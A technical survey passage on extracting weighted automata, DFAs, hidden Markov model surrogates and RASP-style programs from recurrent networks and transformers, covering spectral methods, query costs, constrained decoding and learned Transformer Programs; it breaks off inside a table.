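A learner that gives each distinct row its own state would need at least three states. But the row for b is twice the row for a minus the row for the empty prefix. This holds for every suffix because the WFA's vector after b, (0, 1/3), is twice its vector after a, (1/2, 1/6), minus its vector after the empty prefix, (1, 0). The *rank* of a matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others, and this matrix has rank two.

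Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that a WFA can compute a function exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that this rank is the number of states in the smallest such WFA. The rank cannot exceed the number of states because, in a WFA with n states, each entry of the matrix is the dot product of a vector of n numbers for the prefix and another for the suffix.

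The theorem resembles the Myhill–Nerode theorem, but it counts linearly independent rows instead of distinct ones. In the Hankel matrix of (01)*, with 1 for strings in the language and 0 for the rest, the dead state's row is all zeros. The smallest WFA therefore has two states, while the smallest DFA has three.

### The spectral method

The proof of the theorem also shows how to build the WFA:

1. Choose a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes, both containing the empty string. For every chosen prefix, include all its own prefixes too.
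2. Run the model on every prefix joined to every suffix, and enter the values in a table H. For each symbol σ, fill another table H_σ with σ inserted between prefix and suffix.
3. Compute the *singular value decomposition* of H. This writes H as a sum of tables of rank one, in decreasing order of weight, and the weights are the *singular values*. Keeping the r largest gives H ≈ PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows.
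4. Take P's row for the empty prefix as the initial vector and S's column for the empty suffix as the final vector. The matrix for σ is P⁺H_σS⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a least-squares substitute for the inverse.

If H has the same rank as the infinite matrix and r equals that rank, the recovered WFA is correct on every string.

For the example, the empty string and a are enough as both prefixes and suffixes. The table is small enough to skip the decomposition and set P = H and S to the identity matrix. Eight different strings fill all the tables, and step 4 gives:

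```
initial = (0, 1/24)       final = (1, 0)

M_a =   0   -1/8          M_b = -1/4  -1/48
        1    3/4                  2    1/2
```

This WFA also gives ab the value 5/96 and agrees with the original on every other string, although its matrices are entirely different and some weights are negative. Any invertible change of coordinates produces an equivalent WFA of the same size. The states of a smallest WFA therefore have no fixed meaning, unlike those of a smallest DFA, so the WFA is much harder to read.

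### What the discarded singular values measure

Small irregularities usually give a trained network's table full rank, so the user has to choose r. The first discarded singular value is the smallest error any table of rank r can have in the *spectral norm*, which is the largest factor by which the table of differences can stretch a vector. The squares of the discarded singular values add up to the total squared error over the entries.

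Both figures are errors of the truncated table, and the WFA's error may differ. In a Hankel matrix, the entry for prefix a and suffix b must equal the entry for prefix ab and the empty suffix, since both are the value of the string ab. Truncation usually breaks these equalities, and no WFA can then reproduce the truncated table exactly.

*Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) solves this problem for alphabets with a single symbol. In that case, a result from the 1970s guarantees that the best approximation of rank r can itself be a Hankel matrix, with no loss of accuracy. The paper's algorithm works with any language model, including a transformer. Its error in the spectral norm is at most the first discarded singular value of the infinite matrix plus twice the total probability of the strings too long to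 query. The method represents each string by its length alone, so it doesn't work when the order of symbols matters. *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) addresses larger alphabets.

### Results from recurrent networks

Eyraud and Ayache tested the spectral method on recurrent networks trained on 62 datasets, 48 from the PAutomaC competition and 14 from SPiCe. The PAutomaC data came from random finite-state machines, while SPiCe includes natural language. They measured how often the WFA and the network disagreed about the most likely next symbol, and reported the best result for each dataset across many table sizes and ranks.

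On strings sampled from the networks, disagreement between the WFAs and the networks ranged from 0 to 77 percent across the 48 PAutomaC datasets and was below 20 percent for 21 of them. It was above 50 percent on most SPiCe datasets. Tables that predict the next symbol from the last few symbols matched the SPiCe networks better than the WFAs did. Such tables also often did better than the extracted automata in the PDFA experiments of Weiss and colleagues.

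Sampling prefixes and suffixes from the network instead of uniformly at random reduced average disagreement on PAutomaC from 33.6 to 25.9 percent. Larger tables, with up to 3,000 prefixes and 3,000 suffixes, generally helped too.

Adding states improved the WFAs up to a point, then made them worse. This is probably because step 4 in effect divides by the singular values it keeps, so noise in the smallest ones becomes a large error in the matrices. The best WFAs had about 175 states on average, or 30,625 weights per symbol. That is far fewer than the two million parameters in the networks' recurrent layers, but still too many for a person to interpret.

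The singular values typically dropped steeply and then levelled off. On PAutomaC, between 4 and 34 singular values came before the plateau. Eyraud and Ayache conclude that the networks compute nearly finite-state distributions, and that a WFA with only this many states is close to the best one. Their detailed results only partly support the second claim. On 13 of the 48 PAutomaC datasets, stopping at the plateau increased disagreement by more than 20 percentage points, and on one of them by 59. Dropping small singular values can matter this much because the table holds whole-string probabilities, and most long strings have probabilities smaller than even a tiny error.

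### Rewriting an attention layer as a recurrence

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* applies the spectral method to a decoder-only transformer with a single attention layer. The paper first rewrites the layer as a recurrent network. Let sᵢ be the attention score of position i, the product of the last token's query and the key at i, and let vᵢ be the value vector there. The network reads the positions in order and keeps a number g and a vector f:

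```
g_i = log( e^g_(i-1) + e^s_i )

f_i = ( e^s_i × v_i  +  e^g_(i-1) × f_(i-1) ) / ( e^g_(i-1) + e^s_i )
```

At the end, it outputs f divided by e^g. This normalises twice, because the update already keeps f as a weighted average of the values. For two positions with scores of 0 and values of 1 and 3, attention should output the average value, 2. The recurrence starts with f = 1 and correctly reaches f = 2, but the final division by e^g = 2 gives 1. Omitting that division fixes the error.

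The scores are a more serious problem. Every sᵢ depends on the query of the last token, so the network needs that token from its first step, before reading it. This violates the requirement that a recurrent network's state after a prefix depend only on that prefix.

This problem can be fixed for one layer without position vectors, because the query then depends only on the last token. The network can keep a separate g and f for every token in the vocabulary, update all the pairs at each step, and output the pair for the token it has just read. If the vectors have length d, the state has d + 1 numbers per vocabulary token.

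The repair fails with a second layer. That layer computes its queries from the first layer's output, which depends on the whole prefix and can take more and more values as strings grow, so no fixed number of pairs can cover all possible queries. Position vectors cause the same difficulty in a single layer unless string length is limited.

The spectral method needs only the values of strings, which a program can get by running the transformer, however many layers it has.

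### Error bounds and the identity test

The paper uses all strings of length up to θ as both prefixes and suffixes, and the number of these strings grows exponentially with θ. If r equals the rank of the table, the paper's theorem guarantees the correct value for every string of length up to θ. If the table is only within η of a rank-r matrix in the spectral norm, the error on each of these strings is at most Cη.

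The paper does not give a formula for C, so nobody can calculate the bound for an actual model. C supposedly depends only on θ, the size of the alphabet and r. But step 4 divides by the retained singular values, so one would expect C to depend on the smallest of these too.

A third guarantee covers strings of every length, but it assumes that the WFA's error on strings longer than θ is at most twice the probability the target distribution gives them. The construction does not ensure this, and a WFA fitted to short strings can assign values that grow exponentially on longer ones.

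The paper also proposes an *identity test*, which uses samples from a language model to decide whether the model's distribution is close to that of a known WFA. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all strings. The test picks a length such that the WFA gives longer strings a total probability of less than ε/3, and rejects if more than ε/3 of the samples are longer than that. Otherwise it passes the shorter samples to a standard test for finite sets.

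The test should accept when the distance is below ε and reject when it is above ε. No test can do this reliably from a finite number of samples, because distances just below and just above ε are almost impossible to tell apart. The standard test therefore guarantees a correct answer only for distances below ε/3 or above ε, but the proof ignores this gap. The theorem also requires a reference distribution that a WFA with non-negative weights can represent. The spectral method often produces negative weights, so a user would have to find an equivalent WFA without them before applying the test to an extracted one. The paper reports no experiments with the extraction or the test, which it attributes to the exponential complexity.

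### A function that no WFA computes

Even a very simple attention layer can compute a function that has no exact WFA. A head that gives every position the same weight can output the share of a's in a string, like the RASP program at the start. On a string of i a's followed by j b's, the output is i/(i + j). One part of the Hankel matrix is:

| Prefix | Suffix: b | Suffix: bb | Suffix: bbb |
|---|---|---|---|
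| a | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| aa | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| aaa | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

Dividing the i-th row by i leaves the entries 1/(i + j), which form a *Cauchy matrix*. The determinant of a Cauchy matrix with entries 1/(xᵢ + yⱼ) is a fraction whose numerator is the product of all the differences between pairs of x's and between pairs of y's. Here the x's are all distinct and so are the y's, so the determinant is not zero. Multiplying each row by i again keeps it nonzero, so the n × n version of this table has rank n for every n. The full Hankel matrix therefore has infinite rank, and by the theorem no WFA computes the share of a's.

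One two-state WFA can count the a's and another can count all the symbols, but no WFA can divide one count by the other. In *Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata*, Li, Rabusseau and Precup (2017) replace the matrices with small neural networks, partly to handle functions that no WFA can compute.

Some WFA still gives the right value to every string up to a given length, because there are finitely many such strings. For the share of a's, this WFA can be quite small. In a string of length n with i a's, the share is i × 1/n, and 1/n is the area under the curve xⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. A rule due to Gauss replaces this area with a weighted sum of the curve's heights at r fixed points, and is exact for every n up to 2r. For each point x, two states are enough to compute i × xⁿ⁻¹, by counting the a's and multiplying by x at every step.

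With five points, this gives a WFA of ten states that computes the exact share for all 2,046 non-empty strings of up to ten symbols. On longer strings its values drift. For strings made only of a's, where the share is always 1, it gives:

| Length | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the ten-state WFA | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

### Low rank in the logits of large transformers

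Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured the rank of a related table for several large models, including OLMo, Llama and Gemma. Its rows are also beginnings of texts, but each column pairs a continuation with a possible next token. The entries are that token's logits instead of string probabilities, shifted so that they average zero over the vocabulary. A later paper on the same approach, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), reports that logits have much more structure than raw probabilities.

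The experiment on the seven-billion-parameter OLMo used about 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, and kept 50 likely tokens per continuation. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). If the exponent's magnitude is above one half and the pattern continues, then for any chosen accuracy a fixed rank is enough to approximate tables of every size, whereas below one half the necessary rank grows with the table. The magnitude was 0.374 for an untrained one-billion-parameter OLMo, so the low-rank structure comes from training.

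However, OLMo-7b is only slightly above the threshold. At 0.536, the bound on the relative error of a rank-r approximation shrinks as r^(−0.036), so halving the bound takes a rank roughly 200 million times as large. Golowich and colleagues also measured the error in the next-token distributions directly. More encouragingly, this error fell steadily between ranks 5 and 500, following nearly the same curve for tables of different sizes.

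They used the structure to write one prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows of other prompts, whose tokens they had shuffled into nonsense. They then generated a continuation by applying the same weights to the nonsense prompts' logits. Over 15 tokens, the resulting distributions were closer to those of the one-billion-parameter OLMo than an earlier training checkpoint's were. Finding the weights still required running OLMo on the original prompt, and each new token required running it on the nonsense prompts.

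If the table's rank is exactly d, the model is equivalent to a network that updates a vector of d numbers with one matrix per token, as a WFA does. The network then applies a softmax to get the next token's probabilities, and its matrices may change between positions. Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn such a network from a polynomial number of logit queries. The proof assumes an exact rank, but the models they measured have only approximately low rank.

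## The cost of long inputs and large vocabularies

A polynomial number of queries can still be too many to run. L*-nsp, which extracts a DFA for a language model's truncated support, takes polynomial time, but Bhattamishra and colleagues report that it struggles beyond a few thousand states. Its running time depends on the size of the vocabulary, the number of states and the length of the strings. There are ways around a large vocabulary, even though it looks like the worst of the three. The number of states is much harder to reduce because it reflects how the model behaves.

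### Vocabulary

An observation table has a row for every state and for every one-symbol extension of a state, so filling it takes roughly states × suffixes × symbols queries. In L*-nsp, each counterexample adds both a state and a suffix, so the number of queries grows with the square of the number of states. The figures in the table below are for 1,000 states, 1,000 suffixes and 1,000 queries a second, which is an optimistic rate for a large model.

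| Alphabet | Symbols | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four types of bracket | 8 | 8 million | 2.2 hours |
| All bytes | 256 | 256 million | 3 days |
| GPT-2's tokens | 50,257 | 50 billion | 19 months |
| Qwen2-VL's tokens | about 152,000 | 152 billion | 4.8 years |

Some vocabularies are larger still. Gemma 3, an open model that Google released in 2025, has about 262,000 tokens.

The spectral method is far slower if it uses every short string as a prefix and a suffix, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes. With GPT-2's tokens and a maximum length of two, there are about 2.5 billion prefixes and as many suffixes. The table that pairs them has more than six billion billion entries and would take 200 million years to fill at the same rate. The paper suggests sampling to reduce the computation.

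A truncation rule can reduce the number of queries L*-nsp needs. One run of the model on a state's access string shows which tokens the rule allows next. Any other token leads to the dead state whatever follows, so the learner can fill in those rows without queries. Omit-Zero, the PDFA learner of Carrasco and colleagues, already skips impossible symbols in this way. If the rule allows 50 tokens per state on average, GPT-2's 50 billion queries fall to 50 million, which take 14 hours. A tree can save more, because placing a prefix among 1,000 states takes only about ten queries if the tree is balanced, instead of a full row of 1,000. Truncation saves less under a rule such as top-p, which can allow thousands of tokens where the model spreads probability widely, and without truncation there are no impossible symbols to skip.

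### Why slightly wrong models need many states

When Bhattamishra and colleagues applied L*-nsp to poorly trained models, the supports typically had thousands of states. The algorithm found about 1,000 of them, slowed down, and sometimes had not finished after a day. Models that looked perfect also had larger supports than their target languages. In each case below, all 1,000 strings sampled from the model were correct.

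| Language | States in the target | States extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 26 |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 28 |
| Bounded Dyck, 2 types, depth 2 | 8 | 189 |
| Bounded Dyck, 3 types, depth 3 | 41 | 87 |

A single error is enough to enlarge the automaton. Suppose a model gets Parity right on every string except one string w of 20 symbols. A DFA for this model must track whether the input so far is a prefix of w, because the error can still occur only if it is. The DFA therefore needs 23 states instead of 2, with one for each of the 21 prefixes of w (including the empty string and w itself) and the two ordinary Parity states for all other inputs.

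Errors that follow a pattern can require just as many DFA states. If a model computes Parity correctly up to length 100 and rejects everything longer, its DFA needs 201 states, because it has to count symbols as well as track whether the number of 1s is odd.

Parity is prone to such errors because of its *sensitivity*, the number of positions at which changing one symbol changes the answer. For Parity, this is the full length of the string. For majority, which asks whether a binary string has more 1s than 0s, a single change matters only when the count is nearly tied, so the average sensitivity grows only with the square root of the length. High sensitivity causes the steep minima of the training loss that Hahn and Rofin describe, so small errors in the weights hurt performance on Parity more as strings get longer.

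If a transformer solves Parity by averaging over the input, changing one symbol in a string of length n shifts the share of 1s by 1/n, and the answer has to flip each time. The network must separate shares 0.1 apart at length 10 and 0.01 apart at length 100. Slightly inaccurate weights can then give wrong answers for only some combinations of length and number of 1s. To reproduce such errors on all strings of up to 40 symbols, a DFA may have to track both the length and the number of 1s, which gives 861 combinations. A small numerical error can therefore lead to a large automaton, though nobody has established that the 26-state Parity automaton arose in this way.

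### Long strings and counting

Testing a network against a DFA on short strings could rule out disagreement on longer ones if the network's number of states had a known bound. Two DFAs with m and n states that recognise different languages must disagree on some string of length at most m + n − 2. If a network were known to behave like a DFA with at most 26 states, someone could compare it with the two-state Parity machine on all 134 million binary strings of up to 26 symbols, in about 37 hours at 1,000 queries a second. But queries alone cannot establish the bound, and larger alphabets or more states quickly make the strings too numerous to test.

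GPT-2 has a context window of 1,024 tokens, so the set of strings it can accept within that window is finite. Every finite language is regular, so a DFA for this set exists, but it may be too large to find or store.

A DFA can grow quickly on counting tasks. To decide majority for strings of up to 100 symbols, it must track the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s, from −50 to 50. It can stop counting there because once the difference passes 50 in either direction, too few symbols remain to reverse the result. The second column of numbers in this table is for strings with two types of bracket. Each type must balance, but the two need not nest properly with each other, so the DFA tracks two counts at once.

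| Longest string | States for majority | States for two independent bracket types |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 22 |
| 100 | 101 | 1,327 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 125,752 |

A program that compares the share of ones with one half has the same few lines at every input length, as does Weiss and colleagues' RASP program for the brackets. The automaton also fails once strings exceed the length it was built for. On 60 ones followed by 55 zeros, the 101-state automaton stops counting at 50, subtracts 55 and wrongly reports a majority of zeros.

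Commercial models have offered context windows of a million tokens since 2024. A DFA for majority over such a window would need about a million states, and the table used to learn it would need as many suffixes. Even with only two symbols, filling the table would take two trillion queries, or 63 years at 1,000 a second, and many of the queries would be hundreds of thousands of symbols long.

### What the remedies give up

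Caching and batching save time without reducing fidelity. Different cells of an observation table often stand for the same string. In the run of L* on (01)*, for instance, the final table had 18 cells but only 14 different strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues store the answers for the 100,000 most recently used strings. They also point out that the queries needed to close a table can run in any order, so a graphics processor could handle many at once. A tenfold gain in speed would cut the 19 months for GPT-2 to about two months, but the learner would still have to discover the states one after another, since each new hypothesis depends on the last counterexample.

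A guiding automaton reduces the alphabet itself, but the extracted automaton then describes only the restricted model. Sampling from the result can be fast. Carrasco and colleagues needed 308 seconds, most of it for extraction, to learn a PDFA for GPT-2's numeric tokens and draw 10,000 numbers from it, while the Outlines library needed 400 seconds to draw as many. But the PDFA's string lengths and later digits did not match those of the guided model, so the comparison is weak evidence about speed at equal fidelity.

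Grouping tokens under conditions such as "any digit" or "any closing bracket" keeps every token in the vocabulary. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) stores constraint automata in a similar form, with a single edge for all the tokens that lead from one state to another. If a learner could sort GPT-2's tokens into 20 groups and query one representative of each, the table of 1,000 states would need 20 million queries, which would take less than six hours. But someone has to choose the groups before knowing how the model treats their members. For example, a group for "any digit" would hide the fact that a model gives the digit 7 a higher probability than other digits.

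Stopping early always produces an automaton, but the automaton is no longer guaranteed to agree with the sampled strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried this with their prompted seven-billion-parameter model on the language with two types of brackets, where L*-nsp passed 1,000 states without finishing. An intermediate DFA with about 384 states got every label right on about 64 percent of new strings, far below the completed extractions for the other prompted languages.

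### Hidden Markov models fitted to samples

Other methods keep the full vocabulary and fit a surrogate of fixed size to text that the model has generated. The most common surrogate is a *hidden Markov model*, or HMM, which randomly emits a token and then randomly chooses its next state, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An HMM is a weighted automaton with no negative weights. With h states and V tokens, it has h² transition probabilities, hV token probabilities and h starting probabilities, as *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) sets out. Training adjusts these probabilities to make the sampled text as probable as possible. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of samples and parameters, and the learner doesn't have to fill a table of queries.

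The main purpose of these surrogates is to control the language model. Suppose a user wants a sentence that ends with "in the park". To choose the next word well, a program needs to know how likely each candidate is to lead to such an ending, and computing this with the language model would mean summing over an exponential number of continuations. A system from 2023 called GeLaTo uses an HMM to estimate this probability when certain keywords must appear. In its successor Ctrl-G, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extend the method to any constraint that a DFA can express. At each step, the program chooses the next token with a probability proportional to

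P(token, from the language model) × P(constraint will be met, from the HMM).

If the language model gives "walking" a probability of 0.3 and "driving" 0.7, and the HMM gives a 0.02 chance of reaching "in the park" after "walking" and 0.002 after "driving", the products are 0.006 and 0.0014. After normalization, "walking" has a probability of 81 percent. Ctrl-G computes the HMM's probabilities exactly, working backwards from the last position to find the chance of success for every combination of HMM state, DFA state and remaining length. For n tokens, a DFA with m edges and an HMM with h states, this takes time proportional to n × m × h² and requires no queries to the language model.

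For a language model with seven billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues fitted an HMM with 32,768 states and about two billion parameters to five million samples. They used the same number of states for GPT-2 large, where the formula above gives 2.7 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-2 large has. Such surrogates make certain calculations possible, but they are too large for a person to read.

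It isn't especially faithful either. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, fitted an HMM to GPT-2 large and gave the HMM the opening "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed the HMM's predictions, although words such as "season" and "game" should have become much less likely.

They also prove a limit on how much information an HMM can carry from the prefix to the continuation. All of it has to pass through the current state, so it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, or 15 bits for 32,768 states. Identifying one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes up to 15.6 bits, so an HMM of this size cannot always store even the last token it read. The same argument applies to DFAs and PDFAs. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, and an automaton that can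 store any two of GPT-2's tokens needs 2.5 billion states. This is a more basic obstacle than the number of queries, because it would remain even with unlimited queries.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues work around the limit on the prefix side by using the transformer to process the text so far. A small added layer turns the transformer's final vector into probabilities for the HMM's states, and the HMM models only the text that follows. They measured fidelity by *perplexity*, which is lower when a surrogate gives higher probability to text that the language model produced. The change lowered perplexity by 10 to 15 percent overall and by 60 percent for the next token. At most log h bits still reach the continuation, but the transformer now determines which bits those are. The surrogate no longer works without the transformer, however, which limits its value as an explanation.

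| Language model | HMM states | Text used for fitting | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2, 7 billion parameters | 32,768 | 5 million samples | Constraints met, human ratings of the text |
| GPT-2 large | typically 4,096 | 10 million samples of up to 32 tokens | Perplexity, quality and toxicity of the text |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 152,100, with compressed matrices | Image captions of up to 32 tokens | Toxicity of captions |

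Most of these measures evaluate the combined system's text, and the results can be excellent even if the HMM is a poor copy. Ctrl-G met the constraints in 100 percent of test cases because its calculation rules out any token after which the DFA can no longer accept in time. A much worse HMM would rule out the same tokens, as long as it gave every possible token some probability. Better fidelity also made little difference to toxicity. GPT-2's average maximum toxicity score fell from 0.385 to 0.163 with a standard HMM, and to 0.152 with the one that used the transformer's vector.

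*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing a fitted surrogate with one that treats all tokens as equally likely and so contains no information about the language model. On planning tasks with strict constraints, each won some tests by a few points. The fitted surrogate did worse where a plan needed an unusual action. Two actions that the constraints required, SLEEP and PLUGIN, never appeared in about 100 million sampled tokens, so the surrogate gave them almost no probability and steered the model away from them. A surrogate fitted to samples can be accurate on typical text but useless for rare behaviour, which safety checks often need to detect.

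Later systems are less affected by an inaccurate HMM. Dang and colleagues use the HMM only to propose tokens for a batch of partial texts, then reweight and resample the texts according to the language model's probabilities. With enough texts, the results approach the language model's true distribution under the constraint, so a poor HMM increases computing time but does not reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) gives the language model only the task and uses a separate component with an HMM to enforce the output format.

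Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, express the constraint as a nondeterministic automaton (NFA), which can follow several paths at once and can be exponentially smaller than the equivalent DFA. To recognize binary strings whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, an NFA needs 11 states and a DFA needs 1,024. Computing the exact probability of satisfying the constraint is intractable for NFAs in general, so Sun and Meel estimate it by sampling, with a guaranteed limit on the error. That limit applies to the difference between their estimate and the HMM's exact answer, not to the difference between the HMM and the language model.

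### Markov chains from clustered activations

LUNA, a framework that Da Song and colleagues published in 2023, builds its surrogate, a Markov chain, from the transformer's activations. It records the hidden vector at each token, reduces the number of dimensions, and divides the vectors into cells with a grid or a clustering algorithm. Each cell becomes a state, and the transition probabilities are the shares of times that one cell follows another in the recorded text. Because LUNA only counts observed transitions, it never has to start the transformer from the centre of a cell. Older clustering methods for recurrent networks need that step, which prevents them from working on transformers.

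Vocabulary size hardly matters here, because the states come from vectors and the analyst chooses how many there are. But two prefixes in the same cell can have very different continuations, and the chain averages over them. Song and colleagues mainly use the chain to flag suspicious outputs, such as hallucinations and responses to adversarial prompts, by checking whether a text passes through unusual states or transitions. A chain can do this well even if it cannot predict the model's next token, so detection accuracy does not measure fidelity in the sense used for DFAs and PDFAs.

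## Reading programs from compiled and specially built transformers

Reading a program from a transformer's weights avoids the large tables of queries that make automata take a lot of computation to learn. However, an ordinary transformer's weights may not correspond to any short program, so researchers have also studied easier cases where the network is certain to contain a program, either because someone compiled one into it or because its design only allows it to represent programs.

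### Compiling RASP into weights

The compiler in *Tracr* first works out every value each variable of a RASP program can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. A *categorical* variable, such as a letter, has one dimension per possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the rest. A *numerical* variable has a single dimension that holds the number.

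For example, one program computes the running share of the letter x. Its compiled model has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the inputs. A feed-forward layer writes the variable `is_x` into the 13th, and an attention head in the next layer averages it and writes the result, `frac_prevs`, into the 14th. On the input "xacx" they contain:

| Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
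| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler approximates RASP's true-or-false selections with softmax weights by giving selected positions a score of 100 and the others 0. It can also give a marker at the start of the input a score of 50, so that the head attends to the marker only when the program selects nothing.

Because the compiler labels every dimension, a researcher can check whether an extraction method found `is_x`, and in the right layer, as well as whether the extracted program gives the right output. In 2023, Conmy and co-authors used compiled models this way to test a method that finds the parts of a transformer responsible for a behaviour. The compiler's developers call such tests a minimum bar, since compiled models are simpler than trained ones.

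They also found that compressing a compiled model can easily make the compiler's labels inaccurate, even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. To make a compiled sorting model more realistic, they trained a matrix to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions, and penalised any change in the layers' outputs. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. It apparently stored each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiler had used one dimension per position.

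### A decompiler trained on compiled models

A compiler can produce as many pairs of programs and weights as a researcher wants. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. This decompiler reads each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece. They tested it on 1,000 further programs, once with the correct preceding pieces of code supplied at each step and once with only its own earlier output.

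| Share of test programs | Given the correct preceding code | On its own |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Behaves like the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract gives figures of more than 30 percent for exact reproduction and more than 70 percent for equivalent behaviour, but they come from different tests. The second column is the relevant one because someone decompiling an unknown model doesn't have the correct code to supply.

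Some of the success may come from recognising familiar programs. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 5 percent were duplicates, and about 60 percent gave the same outputs as another program on 1,000 test inputs. The full training set is more than 50 times as large as this sample, so it probably contains copies or equivalents of many test programs.

Methods that work on compiled weights may not work on trained ones. Compiled matrices consist mostly of zeros, while trained ones are dense, and trained networks often store several features in overlapping directions. Rotating a compiled model's residual stream, and adjusting the matrices to match, fills in most of the zeros without changing the model's output. A decompiler trained only on unrotated models would probably fail on the rotated one. More fundamentally, every model in the training set has a program of at most 12 lines,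 while a trained model may have no short program.

Size is another obstacle, because the decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. At the same ratio, a model with a billion parameters would need a decompiler with a trillion.

### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, keep the compiler's layout but let training choose the program. They restrict the transformer as follows:

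- Each attention head and feed-forward layer writes its output to new dimensions, as a new variable.
- Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.
- A learned table assigns one key value to each query value. The head copies the value from the nearest position with that key, or from the start marker if there is none. Some heads count the matching positions instead.
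- Each feed-forward layer reads two variables and acts as a lookup table.

In one task, the model reads alternating letters and numbers and must output the number that followed an earlier occurrence of the last letter. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. Friedman and colleagues trained a model with two layers of one attention head each. The first head learned to copy the previous token, so the position of the 1 also stores an a. At the final a, the second head attends to the position that stores an a and copies the 1 from it. The model made no mistakes on its test set.

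Gradient descent cannot directly train a choice between separate options, because there is no small step from one option to the next. During training, each head instead reads a weighted mixture of variables. The weights are computed by adding random noise to learned scores, dividing by a *temperature*, and applying a softmax. Without the noise, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3, and almost exactly 1 and 0 at 0.01. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, then keep only the highest-scoring option for each choice. A fixed procedure converts the result into Python, writing the tables as if-statements. The final classifier keeps its ordinary numerical weights.

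### Accuracy and program length

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket languages. They scored each output token separately. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained new models on the same tasks for *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) and also counted how many complete answers were right. The table shows the best model for each task. The line counts are for the original programs, before and after unnecessary code was automatically removed.

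| Task | Tokens right, Friedman and colleagues | Whole answers right, Lee and colleagues | Lines of code | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.79% | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each token's occurrences (histogram) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the tokens that occur equally often (double histogram) | 98.40% | 97.45% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100.00% | 1,503 | 635 |
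| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 16.45% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Brackets, 1 type | 99.30% | 98.60% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Brackets, 2 types | 99.09% | 95.75% | 5,406 | 733 |

On frequency ranking, the model from Lee and colleagues got 82.89 percent of tokens right but only 16.45 percent of complete answers. On addition, a task from a later study, the figures were 75.12 and 2.73 percent.

The programs are also much longer than necessary. A person can sort a list without duplicates in four lines of RASP. One learned sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined relies partly on heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones.

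When Friedman and colleagues doubled the input length and vocabulary to 16, ordinary transformers did better than the constrained ones on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case. They attribute the gap mainly to training. Reversing a string has a simple solution with two layers and one head in each, but constrained models of that size got only about 24 percent of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention choices and the feed-forward layer's inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three models reached 99.9 percent and the third 80.8 percent. When they left only the second head's matching table to training, accuracy fell to 40 percent or less. The constrained network could therefore represent the solution, but gradient descent did not find it unaided.

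### What readable code makes possible

Lee and colleagues had a histogram program with a perfect test score. A solver, which searches for inputs that violate a specification, found that the program answers 6 at every position when the input is seven copies of the number 4. One line of the code correctly counts seven, but the final answer is wrong because the program chooses it from a list of labels taken from the training data, and the list stops at 6.

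A second histogram model failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, or about one in 8,000, so a random test could easily miss the failures. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all five were correct on every input. Verifying every input is stronger evidence than measuring accuracy on a sample, but it is feasible only for short inputs. For the double histogram, the solver took about 100 minutes at length seven and had not finished after eight hours at length eight.

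The frequency-ranking programs are much harder to understand. Each has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention heads and feed-forward layers. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but one program returns 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to the classifier's scores for the second place:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
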